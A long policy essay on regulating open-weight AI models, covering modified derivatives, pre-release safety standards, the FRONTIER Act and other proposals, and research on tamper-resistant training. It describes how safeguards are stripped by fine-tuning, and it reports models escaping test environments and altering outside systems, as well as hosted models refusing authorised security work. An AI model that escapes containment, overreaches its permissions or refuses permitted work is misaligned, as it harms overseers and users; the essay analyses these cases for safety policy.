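People also modify models in ways that a compute test was not designed for, such as merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Merging needs almost no computation. SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as exposing a model to additional data, which merging does not do, so a merged copy of a covered model would have been a derivative however much it had changed. If two covered models from different developers were merged, both developers would presumably have been responsible for the result.

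In Europe, anyone assessing whether a merged model has systemic risk must include the compute used to train the weights that went into it. The guidelines do not explain what to do when those weights have a common ancestor. If someone merges two fine-tuned copies of a model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, only counting the ancestor twice takes the total past the 10^25 threshold. Counting it once makes more sense, since the training happened only once. It is also unclear whether the modification counts as using almost no compute, or all the compute that went into the added weights. On the second view, the person who merged the models could easily become a provider.

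Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the answers of another, called the teacher. The new model may closely resemble the teacher without containing any of its weights. Under the April version of SB 1047, lawyers could have argued about whether such a model was "entirely independently trained". Under the final text, it was not a copy, so it was not a derivative of the teacher. The final text also required the teacher's developer to consider whether people could use the teacher to create another covered model, but most distilled models would have been too small to be covered.

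The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The EU's rules, by contrast, do not count the computing used to train the original model.

A distilled model can also derive from two companies' models, taking its weights from one and much of its behaviour from the other. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, carry both an MIT licence and the licence terms of the base models they started from, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A test that compares fine-tuning compute with the original training compute accounts only for the source of the weights.

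Tools change what a model can do without changing its weights. A model that can only answer questions about software flaws becomes more dangerous when somebody connects it to a program that scans networks and runs code. SB 1047 treated this combination as a derivative, so the original developer's duties still covered it, although the bill excluded harm to which the model had not materially contributed. Adding tools uses no training compute, so it cannot reach the one-third threshold in the EU guidelines. The person who adds them may instead be the provider of an AI system, which is subject to separate rules under the AI Act.

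### Chains of modifiers

Several people may have modified a model before someone downloads it, and the new user often cannot tell how much fine-tuning they did. The August amendments to SB 1047 therefore counted a person as a developer only if their own fine-tuning reached the whole threshold. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop people from deliberately splitting a large project into small ones.

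The final text of the bill can be read two ways when a model goes through an unplanned chain of modifications. Suppose four companies, one after another, each add 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning to the previous company's version, and each spends more than $10 million. If the bill counts the total, the last version has had 4 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, which is too much for a derivative. The original developer would not be responsible for it, but none of the four companies would have done enough to become its developer. If the bill counts each step separately, the original developer would be responsible for the work of four companies it might never have heard of.

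The European Commission's guidelines do not explain whether to add successive modifications together either. Ten companies could each use 30 percent of the original compute, three times the original in total, without any of them becoming a provider. The guidelines don't make the original developer the provider of those versions. It must still assess its own model's risks, which would include those from foreseeable modifications, but this duty doesn't make it responsible for a version that somebody else has heavily rebuilt.

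Adding up the whole chain would close this gap, but whoever took the total past the threshold would acquire all the duties, even if they had contributed only a few hours of fine-tuning. A fairer rule might make the last large contributor responsible, though that contributor could be hard to identify.

### Other tests

Legislators could judge a modified model by whether it can do something significantly new or dangerous, instead of by how much computing the modification took. This capability test is already the Commission's underlying standard, and it is the one closest to the purpose of safety laws. But somebody has to test both versions, and the result will depend on which tests they choose and how hard they try. A small modifier could not do this reliably, and would learn only after finishing the work whether it had duties. The test could also miss the hobbyist's copy, because removing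 refusals may add no new ability and only let users reach abilities the model already had.

Intended use is a familiar test in product law. The Commission's guidelines cite the EU's general guide to product rules, under which important changes to a product's original performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. The test could work when a company turns a general model into a medical adviser, but it works badly for general-purpose models because they have no single purpose that a modification could change. It also depends on whoever modifies the model describing their purpose honestly, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack is likely to call it security research.

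A rule that made whoever removed a safeguard responsible for the result would assign the hobbyist's copy to the hobbyist, who chose to make it more dangerous. But well-meant fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, so the rule would also catch people who didn't know they had removed anything. Some published models also have few safeguards to remove. If the rule released the original developer from responsibility as well, it would reward the flimsy refusals that Mowshowitz warned about. How a court should divide liability between a careless developer and a malicious modifier is a separate question, and it could hold each partly liable.

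Under a test based on actual control, responsibility for a copy falls on whoever can change or stop it. The Commission uses a version of this test to decide who made a modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's servers, the provider may still hold the resulting weights, and the guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor. If the provider counts as the modifier, the result is a later stage of its own model, however much computing the modification took. Control is the right test for shutdown and monitoring, since only the person in control can do either. It is much less suitable for duties that apply before release. A developer that published its weights would stop being responsible for any downloaded copy on the day of release, and responsibility would pass to thousands of people, most of whom know far less about the model.

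Much of the difficulty comes from using one threshold to assign several different duties. The final version of SB 1047 partly avoided this by basing shutdown and incident-reporting duties on control of the model, and duties about derivatives on the amount of computing used. A law could go further and require modifiers to document their changes, while leaving the original developer responsible for cheap modifications that it could have anticipated. This would be more complicated than a single threshold, but it would give hobbyists some duties without giving them all of a developer's.

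### Keeping track of where a model came from

All these tests require knowing what a model started as and how it has been changed since. The usual record is a model card, a page published with the weights that describes the model. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a card, and 75 percent of the models had some specific information about safety. That figure probably overstates how well safety was documented, because the survey looked for safety keywords, and a card can mention a risk without explaining how anyone tested for it. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

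The survey also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way whether they trained their model on another model's answers or distilled it from a larger one. Someone who downloads such a model cannot tell where its refusals came from or how well they will hold up. Chae and colleagues warn that safety information also gets separated from a model as people modify and republish it. A regulator faced with a dangerous copy might be unable to identify the original, let alone calculate whether a modifier had used a third of the original's compute.

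One proposal is a standard card that lists the models a new one descends from, along with any distillation and synthetic training data. Hosting sites could carry this record forward automatically, and developers could sign it cryptographically. A signature shows who wrote the record and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is true. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting sites verify documentation and restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse. This would give ordinary modifiers a reason to keep the record intact, but it would do nothing about copies shared elsewhere.

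## What must a developer show before release, and who checks it?

Once an open-weight model is released, an order to shut it down would not stop the copies people have already downloaded. Rules meant to prevent harm from open weights therefore have to work before release. They need to specify how confident the developer must be that the model is safe, and whether anyone outside the company has to agree. The argument over California's SB 1047 was largely about how confident the developer must be. The federal proposals of 2026 pay more attention to who checks the model and who can stop its release.

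### Three standards of proof in SB 1047

Early versions of SB 1047 relied on a "positive safety determination", which also ended the shutdown duty. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the March 2024 text, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, or came close to having one, after allowing a margin for safety. A capability was hazardous if it made it significantly easier to create mass-casualty weapons or cause comparable disasters. Such a capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model, so training the model to refuse harmful requests did not help a developer meet this standard.

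A later version of the bill instead required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), the bill stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". In August, legislators replaced this standard with a duty to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks. The assurance standard was probably stricter, according to the Brookings article, which also notes that courts have hundreds of years of experience with reasonable care.

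The choice of standard matters most when a test is inconclusive. Suppose a company wants to publish a model's weights and has its own specialists fine-tune the model on virology data for a month. The model still makes mistakes that would probably cause an amateur to fail, but the specialists think a better-funded team could correct them with further training.

Under the March text, the company could hardly have made the determination, because it had to allow for modifications by outside experts. It could still have released the model, but only after putting reasonable safeguards in place and setting requirements for anyone who built derivatives, and only if no unreasonable risk remained. A company hosting the same model would also have been unable to make the determination, but it could then have relied on filters and account checks.

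Under reasonable assurance, the company would have needed good grounds for thinking the remaining risk acceptable, perhaps from a second, better-funded attempt. Reasonable care depends more on how the company behaves. If careful companies would publish after a month of such tests, this one could too, even without much confidence in the result. But its specialists had warned it, and a jury might decide that a careful company would have followed up the warning before publishing. Brookings accepts that the bill would have made open release harder if a jury considered it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions, but adds that existing negligence law might lead to the same verdict.

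### What developers would have had to sign

The bill did not require developers to guarantee that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe, though opponents often claimed it did. Researchers at Caltech called this "virtually impossible", and they were right that nobody could give such a guarantee. The March text came closest to requiring one, since even "reasonably" excluding a possibility is demanding. But under that text, a developer that made the safety determination wrongly but in good faith still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. This protection was less useful to a developer that had already published the weights, since it could stop only its own copies.

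The yearly certification mostly covered the developer's own conduct. Under the March text, a company that could not make the safety determination had to certify each year that it was following the bill's rules. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certificate, which had to detail the risks the model might pose. That requirement suggests the certificate was not meant to guarantee safety. The final text also required an annual statement of compliance and a yearly third-party audit. The auditor would have checked whether the company had followed its own safety protocol, not whether the model was safe.

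The bill originally required developers to make their submissions under penalty of perjury. In California, perjury requires knowingly stating something false, so a mistaken prediction about a model would not qualify. Y Combinator, a prominent investor in start-ups, nevertheless promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Legislators later replaced the criminal penalty with the state's usual civil liability for lying to the government.

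No outsider had to approve a release. A late amendment, which Anthropic had requested, also prevented the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices until a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. A lawsuit at that stage might still stop a hosted model in time, but it would usually come too late to contain published weights.

### Three federal proposals

Only one of the three main federal proposals for checking models has a published text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a second proposal. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports what two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person told Reuters about it. The third is a draft that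 Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties for bigger companies | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Very large models from companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
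| Outside evaluator | Licensed by the Commerce Department; required only for the biggest companies | In dispute | Registered with the Commerce Department |
| Power to block | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Federal government, subject to challenge in court | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Grounds for blocking | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Government judges the model unsafe | Same casualty and damage figures, from a near-term risk |
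| Open weights | Covered; publishing weights can require a new risk assessment | No public position | No separate rule in published summaries |
| Status, early December 2026 | In committee while Trahan rewrites it | Unpublished | Privately circulated |

Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act counts publishing weights as deploying a model. It also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that hosted a model for six months and then decided to publish its weights would probably have to report on the risks again, without relying on its findings from when the model was behind the company's filters. This is sensible because the same model can be more dangerous once anyone can download it.

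However, the company could publish that report at the same moment as the weights. The Act has no waiting period, and nobody has to approve the release. Its strictest outside check applies only to developers that, over three years, have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Such a company must hire a licensed evaluator, who judges whether its precautions are enough for its models' benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. The evaluator must report at least every six months, so the company could publish a new model's weights between reports. The evaluator can ask for records at any time and might well know about the release in advance, but could not forbid it. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

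Only developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Smaller developers of covered models mainly have to publish a report on each model and report serious incidents. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, which would cost roughly $200 million at $3 an hour. A well-funded start-up could therefore train a covered model and publish its weights without any outsider having examined it.

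King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the Act for licensing evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This should help the tests keep up with the models. But evaluators must weigh benefits against risks, which is particularly hard for open weights. The benefits are spread among many users and few studies have measured them, while the risks depend partly on modifications that nobody has made yet.

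### Stopping a release in time

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or deployment after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect before any hearing and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. The Secretary could also limit an order to "particular means or channels of access", and so forbid downloads of a model while allowing the company to keep running it behind its own safeguards.

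Unless it provided otherwise, an order would also apply to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. That last group might include a website that kept distributing the files on the developer's behalf, but not someone who had independently downloaded the weights a month earlier. The developer would therefore not have to recall every derivative.

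The requirement that a risk be imminent suits hosted models better than open ones. An attacker might need months to adapt a published model, so the harm could still seem remote on the day of release. By the time it was close, the government could no longer withdraw the model. The FRONTIER Act leaves some room for this because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present long before the harm happens, so Commerce could argue that an irreversible release creates the risk immediately. Anthropic's draft requires the risk to be foreseeable and near-term, which would make that argument harder.

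Anthropic's draft would also require Commerce to persuade a judge before it could halt a model, and no other federal agency could order a lab to stop a release. An outside evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would then take the evidence to court. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, relaying a report by Politico, adds that labs could pay their evaluators as long as this did not affect their independence.

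A judge would be a useful check on a government that misused this power. Anthropic has a particular interest in that check because it had to suspend two models in June under an order with a doubtful legal basis. But delay does more harm with open weights, because people can copy them within hours of release, as they did with WizardLM 2. To be effective, Commerce would have to go to court before publication, with evidence from an evaluator who had already examined the model.

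The Senate draft might suit open weights best, because its blocking power applies to the release itself and, as reported, does not require imminent harm. Developers would also have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, much like the duty of care in the final version of SB 1047. The draft's strictness would depend on what the government tested. If the government judged a model by what people could do after removing its refusals, the draft could amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, but the negotiators had not agreed on who should run the tests.

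None of the three proposals was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. A co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September committee session and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan has since been reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

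The July text would override state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, including much of California's SB 53 and the audits in Illinois. On 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under that version, an open-weight developer could face a state ban on risky releases as well as the federal rules.

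Senator Cruz was hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation.

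### The voluntary federal review

In the meantime, the federal government relies on companies to volunteer their models for review. President Trump signed an executive order in mid-2026 to establish these reviews, according to Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ-Roll Call. The order asks some companies to give the government 30 days with a new model before release, according to Mitchell in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. This period would be especially valuable for an open-weight model.

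Yet the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. The administration has disclosed little about it, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports the exclusion and attributes it partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Both were responding to officials' suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but denies that this justifies exempting open models from safety reviews.

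One of MacCarthy's examples is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model. During a cybersecurity test, a mistake by the outside testing company let the model reach the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason for publishing the weights to excuse Meta from testing the new version as thoroughly as the old one. His argument is persuasive because the new version could share whatever made the old one misbehave.

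Reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves and test the model without them. Critics say that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards in minutes, and this kind of testing is a better reply than the one MacCarthy gives. He replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or distilling it into another model. But a company can inspect fine-tuning on its own servers, and distillation produces a different and often weaker model.

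MacCarthy also thinks reviews must be backed by a ban on models that fail. He argues that a ban could be enforced even after weights are published, because people get them from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on the large clouds, and US law can reach both. He compares this with gun laws, which governments enforce even though some criminals evade them. His argument is good for ordinary companies and casual users but not for determined attackers, and removing weights from hosting sites generally has the same limit. A ban would work much better if it were imposed before the weights were published.

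A more serious argument for keeping open-weight developers out of this particular programme is that they might reasonably not want officials to decide on their releases under criteria they cannot see. MacCarthy himself describes the programme as secretive and as "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse to cooperate may face export controls or other measures. But developers of hosted models have the same complaint. Public criteria and a right to appeal would address it for both groups, whereas exempting open-weight developers would leave their models unreviewed.

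### Should open and closed models face the same test?

In July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He argued that whether open models are riskier should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He made the proposal in a post for Anthropic responding to accusations that the company wanted to ban open weights. In it he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models with dangerous capabilities would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are rarely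 the ones likely to misuse them.

Amodei thinks the tests might find that open weights carry a higher risk, because they are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. He also disputes the claim in that month's open letter from technology companies that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

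Critics often say that Anthropic is using safety to burden its competitors. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) finds the proposal defensible in principle, but notes that a wealthy lab can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. The law firm considers a capability threshold the right solution, provided that AI labs do not set it alone. A well-chosen threshold would answer most of the complaint about cost, because a company that can spend $200 million on training can usually afford a serious evaluation.

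A threshold leaves open the objection that a single standard is harder for open-weight developers to pass. As under SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, a company that hosts a model could pass where one that publishes identical weights fails. This would happen if the examiner tested each product as the public will receive it, because only the host would get credit for filters and account checks. If the examiner tests only the weights, both companies get the same result, but the host might have to withhold a model that its filters and account checks would have made safe to offer.

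Defenders of a common standard can reply that the companies get different results because their releases carry different risks. Mishcon de Reya concedes much of this, noting that nobody can limit how fast a model runs on someone else's hardware. This argument is convincing when the danger is deliberate misuse, which filters and account checks are meant to stop.

The reply is weaker when the danger is that a model will break out during testing. At that stage the developer holds the weights whether or not it plans to publish them, so an open-weight developer has the same means of control as a closed one and would find the same standard no harder to meet. Both kinds of model have caused this problem. OpenAI's unpublished models broke into Hugging Face, and MacCarthy cites researchers' findings that the open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though without intruding on anyone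 else's systems.

Mishcon de Reya notes that in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had reduced the attacking models' refusals, while the hosted models that the defenders tried first still had their refusals in place. The firm adds that hosted models regularly refuse authorized security work, so professionals do it with open-weight models on their own machines. A fair review would count this as a drawback of relying on filters. But it doesn't show that publishing OpenAI's attacking models would have been safe, since criminals would have received them too.

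An examiner would also have to check that a hosted model's filters worked before crediting the company for them. Amazon's researchers, for example, got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. An open-weight developer could pass the same examination, but would mostly have to show that the weights lacked the dangerous capability, or that nobody could easily restore it. Amodei points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one promising way to make open-weight models safer. If such methods worked, open-weight developers could meet a common standard without filters or account checks.

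## Can testing before release cover what others later do to the model?

Testing before release can cover some, but not all, of what others later do to a model. A developer can modify its own model in the ways it expects others to and measure how dangerous the result is. The finding holds for the modifications the developer tried, with the money, data and software it used. People who download the weights may have better data or software, and they can keep trying for years.

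An evaluator of an open-weight model has to judge both the published file and the versions others could cheaply make from it. OpenAI warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the released gpt-oss models to bypass their refusals or to cause harm directly. A certificate would have to cover copies with their refusals removed and copies trained to do new things.

No known technique completely prevents others from undoing a model's safeguards after release. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can do this to any model. Researchers therefore try to make models more tamper-resistant, meaning that it takes more effort to undo their built-in safeguards by modifying the weights.

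### Attacking your own model

Developers that published weights used to report how often the model refused harmful requests as their main estimate of the danger. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the released version. The refusal rate reveals little about how a copy would behave after someone trained it to stop refusing.

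Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a worst-case test instead. The developer trains its own model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, then measures what that version can do without releasing it. If the developer's best attempt falls short of a dangerous level, attempts by people with fewer resources probably will too.

If a developer succeeds in making its model dangerous in a worst-case test, it knows that this can be done. If it fails, the model may be incapable of serious harm, or the testers may have missed something that a later attacker will find. A failed attempt is therefore stronger evidence of safety when the testers were skilled and thorough.

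### What OpenAI found

In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. This is a sensible upper limit on the attacker's abilities, since anyone who could train an equally good model would not need OpenAI's.

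The researchers first made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused, and found it could keep its general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. They compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its High level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help to create a known biological threat.

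The further training substantially improved many of the model's biology scores, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

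The further training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The model's scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, none of the models completed any task without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals could not help.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion suited OpenAI, which wanted to publish the model. However, the researchers also reported that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better at biology than the open-weight models they compared it with. The comparison somewhat overstated gpt-oss's lead, because they did not fine-tune the other models and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

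The study's admitted limits matter more. The training sets were fairly small, and the cyber set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers gave the model only basic tools. They did not train it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, though an attacker might. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so a model's score may not match its usefulness to someone trying to make a weapon.

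### An outside check on the method

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations. One of these led to a correction of the test on laboratory procedures, because an early version had overestimated the models' performance.

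The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

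The most serious gap is the lack of a public threshold for High capability. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached that level. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later added that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not disclose. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to the level at which OpenAI would have withheld gpt-oss. METR would like developers to publish such thresholds, or at least show them to outside reviewers before testing begins.

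The review also left out companies that heavily retrain the model for their own work and publish the result, a group regulators should worry about. If a biology start-up did this with gpt-oss, others could build on a version much better at biology than anything OpenAI had tested. METR notes that this case was outside the study's definition of an attacker.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticize OpenAI for basing its decision on a "moving target" and making it without external oversight. The second criticism is slightly too strong, because METR and other outsiders examined the method. But OpenAI chose the standard and made the decision, so a certificate issued on the same basis would mean only that the company was satisfied.

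### Tests of other open-weight models

In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of fine-tuning test before release. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss but did not present comparable evaluations. These companies may have run such tests privately, but a regulator could not rely on that.

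Governments have also begun to examine open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute of how far the leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cybersecurity. How dangerous a determined person could make a particular model is a separate question, which the institute could also investigate. It could start with the published weights, but an outside evaluator can influence the release itself only if the developer shares the weights beforehand.

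### Training a model to resist tampering

If worst-case tests show that a model would be dangerous, the developer might try to make it harder to modify. One approach is to train the finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge even after later fine-tuning.

Defences meant to withstand fine-tuning have worked poorly so far. Casper and colleagues report that when independent researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one adjustment of the weights). Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. According to Tse and colleagues, techniques meant to make a model "unlearn" information hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and a very small amount of further training can bring it back.

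This fits a more general research finding that later training often changes how a model uses knowledge from pre-training without erasing it. It may be easier to keep a model from learning something than to remove that knowledge later.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Some learned from ordinary text, and others from text with documents related to biological threats removed. The researchers used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents, and in one version they then used a small AI classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep in the last part of training. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. The strictest version removed about one document in twelve, many of them presumably harmless, but the researchers saw no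 loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the missing subjects. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly weakened the other defences. The many people who modify models without meaning any harm could therefore weaken those defences by accident.

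Each attack of ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost only about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the greater obstacle is finding good training data. Their attacks used about 24,000 documents that other researchers had assembled as part of a project costing over $200,000. Truly hazardous documents might be harder to collect, but nobody knows how much harder, or how much they would help an attacker.

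Filtering also could not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied to them later. They answered questions about biological threats well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer, so someone could connect such a model to a search engine to supply what the developer left out. A defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material, helped against this. But none of the defences, alone or combined, stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

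O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. This is a good answer when one passage contains everything the person needs, but it is less reassuring when a project requires combining hundreds of papers and noticing which are wrong. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject can search for information on it as effectively as one that has that knowledge.

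The study also measured harmless stand-ins, and its models were weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half the questions right on a four-choice biology test, where guessing would get a quarter. A filter that works at that level might be less effective on a model that can piece together an answer from general science.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial filtering may achieve very little. Besides filtering out hazardous material, the company roughly halved the amount of training text from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model trained on the full amount, and found no substantial difference in biology. Half as many biology papers may still be enough for a model to learn from. A certificate that mentioned filtering would therefore have to include what the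 developer removed, how much, and whether this reduced the model's knowledge.

### Modules the developer can withhold

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with fixed capabilities. A developer that wanted a different version for a vetted laboratory would have to train another model.

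*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed by AE Studio with Anthropic, for limiting the sensitive knowledge available to people who modify a published model. The method adds small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the network learns from them only some of the time. Deleting the module afterwards removes much of what the model learned about virology. An open-weight developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved customers.

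The researchers measured the effect by comparing each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.5 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. In a small experiment on children's stories, the modular model scored about 0.95 on topics whose modules it kept. It scored 0.61 on one topic whose module the researchers had removed, close to the 0.65 of a model trained without stories on that topic. Both scores are well above zero because general knowledge of English helps a model predict any story.

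A more realistic experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering, and the knowledge was similarly hard to restore. The researchers also trained a filtered model and put the sensitive knowledge into a detachable add-on, a simpler method that worked about as well in the main comparison.

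The modules had a clearer advantage when the training data was badly labelled, as real data often is. With labels on only half the data, the modular model scored 0.60 on removed subjects, against 0.85 for the filtered one (lower is better). A filter misses unlabelled virology papers, so the whole network learns from them. In the modular model, much of what is learned from those papers ends up in the virology module, which the developer can still delete.

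Roland and colleagues provide much weaker evidence on tampering than *Deep Ignorance* does. Their simulated attacker used about 0.5 million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect an attacker with more text to recover some of the knowledge. They also gave the attacker the same amount of text for every model size, while the training data grew with the model. Larger models seemed to resist tampering better, but this may be partly because the attacker had less text relative to the training data.

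Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary, and Anthropic has not used it in its production models. The largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b. The researchers do not yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. They also caution that larger models fell further behind ordinary ones on removed subjects but were still better at those subjects than smaller models in absolute terms. Absolute ability matters for certification, since an attacker doesn't care how much better the complete model would have been.

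The method would also create a new security problem. A developer that published the main network but kept the virology module would have a small file that, if leaked, could restore the missing capability to downloaded copies. Filtering creates no such file, so it may be the safer choice for a developer that wants to publish a single model and has no vetted customers to serve, provided its data is well labelled.

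### What evaluators cannot yet measure

These three studies all tested modified models, but their results cannot be put on a single scale.

| | OpenAI's gpt-oss study | *Deep Ignorance* | Modular training |
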